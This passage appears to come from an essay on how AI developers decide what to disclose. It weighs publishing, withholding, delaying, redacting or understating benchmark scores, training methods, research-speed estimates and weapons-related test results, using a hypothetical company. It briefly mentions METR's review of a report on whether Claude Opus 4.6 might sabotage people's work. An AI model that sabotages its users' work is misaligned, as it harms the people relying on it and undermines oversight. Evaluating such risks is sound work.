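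The question of whether the feared audience would learn something anyway is the easiest to abuse, because a researcher can nearly always say that someone else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set that excuse aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten laboratories have found the same method, and outsiders would need nine months to discover it. If each laboratory reasons that another will publish within weeks, all ten publish and the nine-month delay is lost. Researchers can still fairly count the chance that the feared audience will discover something unaided.

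Openness protects people only if defenders can act on what they learn. It works well for software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that described how to work out a large building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners could fix that only by changing their locks, which is slow and expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that many dangers from AI may be similarly hard to fix.

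### Sorting four kinds of information

Larkfield's answers to the four questions might look like this:

| Information | Who learns something new | What they can do with it | Whether they would learn it anyway | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score of a released model | Mainly the public | Judge progress | Yes, by testing the model | Customers and lawmakers |
| Training method | Rival developers | Build stronger models sooner | Perhaps within months | Hardly anyone |
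| Estimate of research speed | The public and more distant rivals | Prepare, or hurry | Partly, through leaks | Lawmakers and safety researchers |
| Result of a weapons-related test | Unskilled bad actors | Seek the model's help | Only by trial and error | DNA suppliers, security agencies and other developers |

Larkfield should publish the benchmark score, since anyone who might misuse it can get it by running the test. This reasoning doesn't apply to an unreleased model, because rivals can't test it themselves and would learn something from the score. It also doesn't fully apply to a new benchmark, because publishing a good test of how well models do AI research gives every developer a target to train towards, unlike publishing another score on an old test.

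Larkfield should keep the training method to itself, even if rivals will find it within a year, because few people need the method to protect anyone. If it also makes models safer, other developers do need it, and Larkfield could offer it to them privately. Larkfield would then have to judge whether the gain in safety was worth speeding up AI development.

The research speed is the hardest case, because publishing it would help lawmakers prepare but may also make rivals hurry. To reduce this conflict, Larkfield should publish the estimate with its full range, but share the explanation behind it, which would help a rival more than the number would, in confidence with people who can check it. Lawmakers would still get most of what they need, which is how fast the research is going, how sure the company is and whether it expects the pace to keep rising.

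How openly to report a weapons-related test depends largely on the result. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, recommends publishing the study's research question, general method, main findings and limitations. It recommends sharing a full account of how an attacker might proceed only with trusted experts and agencies, and specific weaknesses in a model only with those who can fix them or otherwise need to know.

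The Forum adds that some experts want more openness when a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to find any mistake in that argument, and the details reveal little sensitive information if the developer is right. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

This is sensible, but if Larkfield publishes ten pages whenever its models are safe and one page whenever they aren't, readers can tell from a short report that a model is unsafe, just as they could from a sudden silence. That does little harm while the overall risk level is public anyway. To hide the level too, Larkfield would have to use the same short format every time.

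### Ways of saying part of it

Publishing a conclusion without the method behind it suits information like research speed, where outsiders can act on the conclusion alone. They have to take it on trust, but confidential briefings can partly solve this. For example, in March 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR had read the unredacted report, and its review covered what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

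Each person who receives a confidential briefing is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets will be an attractive target. A briefing also does little good if the recipient has no power to act on the danger and can't tell anyone who does.

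Delaying disclosure is useful when somebody can use the time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing details of a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Waiting for the fix makes better sense, because the fix removes the danger, while the danger may remain after a set period. A deadline is still a good backstop, because it stops a company from putting off disclosure forever. Delaying the figure for research speed is harder to justify, because there is nothing to fix in the meantime and the news is most valuable while it is fresh.

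The remaining option is to say the worrying thing and explain why it calls for caution, much as Karnofsky advised. Larkfield might announce that its research now goes twice as fast but that a full round of safety tests still takes six weeks, so the company makes twice as much progress as before during each round. Officials who hear only about the doubling may think mainly of falling behind, so mentioning the tests helps them see what the speed puts at risk. To reach officials who are worried about a foreign rival, Larkfield could add that it would accept a limit if others did, and name an evaluator who could check compliance. This approach doesn't suit every danger, because a vivid account of what a poisoner could do with a model may attract poisoners.

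### Leaving a gap and giving a low number

All these options leave something out, and Larkfield can either show that something is missing or make what it publishes look complete. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that Larkfield's research pace has doubled, and would set up a monitoring team if that estimate were above 25%. Larkfield's staff think the pace has doubled. If the company announces a speed-up of "at least 1.5 times", the minister may lower the estimate to 10% and do nothing. If it publishes a report with the figure blacked out, the minister's estimate stays at 30% or rises, so the minister sets up the team and can ask to see the figure.

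The blacked-out figure leaves the minister rightly uncertain, while the low figure creates false confidence and removes any reason to ask further questions. If a report always marks its gaps, readers can also take the lack of a mark as evidence that nothing is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it notes every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers have more reason to believe this because METR reported in November that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

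Marking a gap also has drawbacks. News stories often leave out the notice, so many people never learn that anything is missing. People who do see it may imagine something worse than the truth, such as a tenfold speed-up. Rivals also learn from the gap that the company has something worth hiding.

The best argument for publishing a lowered estimate is that a marked gap may reveal that a capability has doubled, while a low number might not. This matters if knowing about the doubling would be enough to make every rival hurry. Someone who believes that the race could kill everyone may think one misleading sentence is a minor wrong by comparison. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his intended victim was hiding, and few would call that wrong.

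But a public understatement misleads voters, customers and safety researchers as well as the murderer. They have done nothing to deserve it and may be relying on what they are told. Rivals are probably the hardest to fool. The speaker also decides for the people who bear the risk, without giving them a chance to object.

Many people judge misleading more harshly than withholding because someone who misleads uses the audience's trust to steer its reasoning, while someone who withholds leaves the audience to reason from what it has. A true statement such as "at least 1.5 times" can still mislead. Withholding can also be wrong. A hotel that keeps quiet about its broken fire alarm wrongs its guests even if nobody asks, and a developer that conceals a specific danger from people who could protect themselves does much the same.

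One way to tell withholding from understating is to ask whether the company could announce its policy. Larkfield can announce that it will black out its methods and mark each redaction, and a legislature can debate that rule and write it into law. If Larkfield announced that it would understate its research speed by a quarter, readers would correct for it. That policy works only if the public doesn't know about it, so the public can't agree to it.

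Short deceptions with a clear end are easier to defend. A software company that discovers a serious flaw may describe the update that fixes it as routine, so that attackers don't go looking for the flaw before customers have installed the update. A few weeks later, it publishes what it fixed. The people it misled were safer for it. Larkfield could not defend misleading people about its research speed in the same way, because no update would protect the public while it waited, and it would have no obvious date on which to admit the truth.
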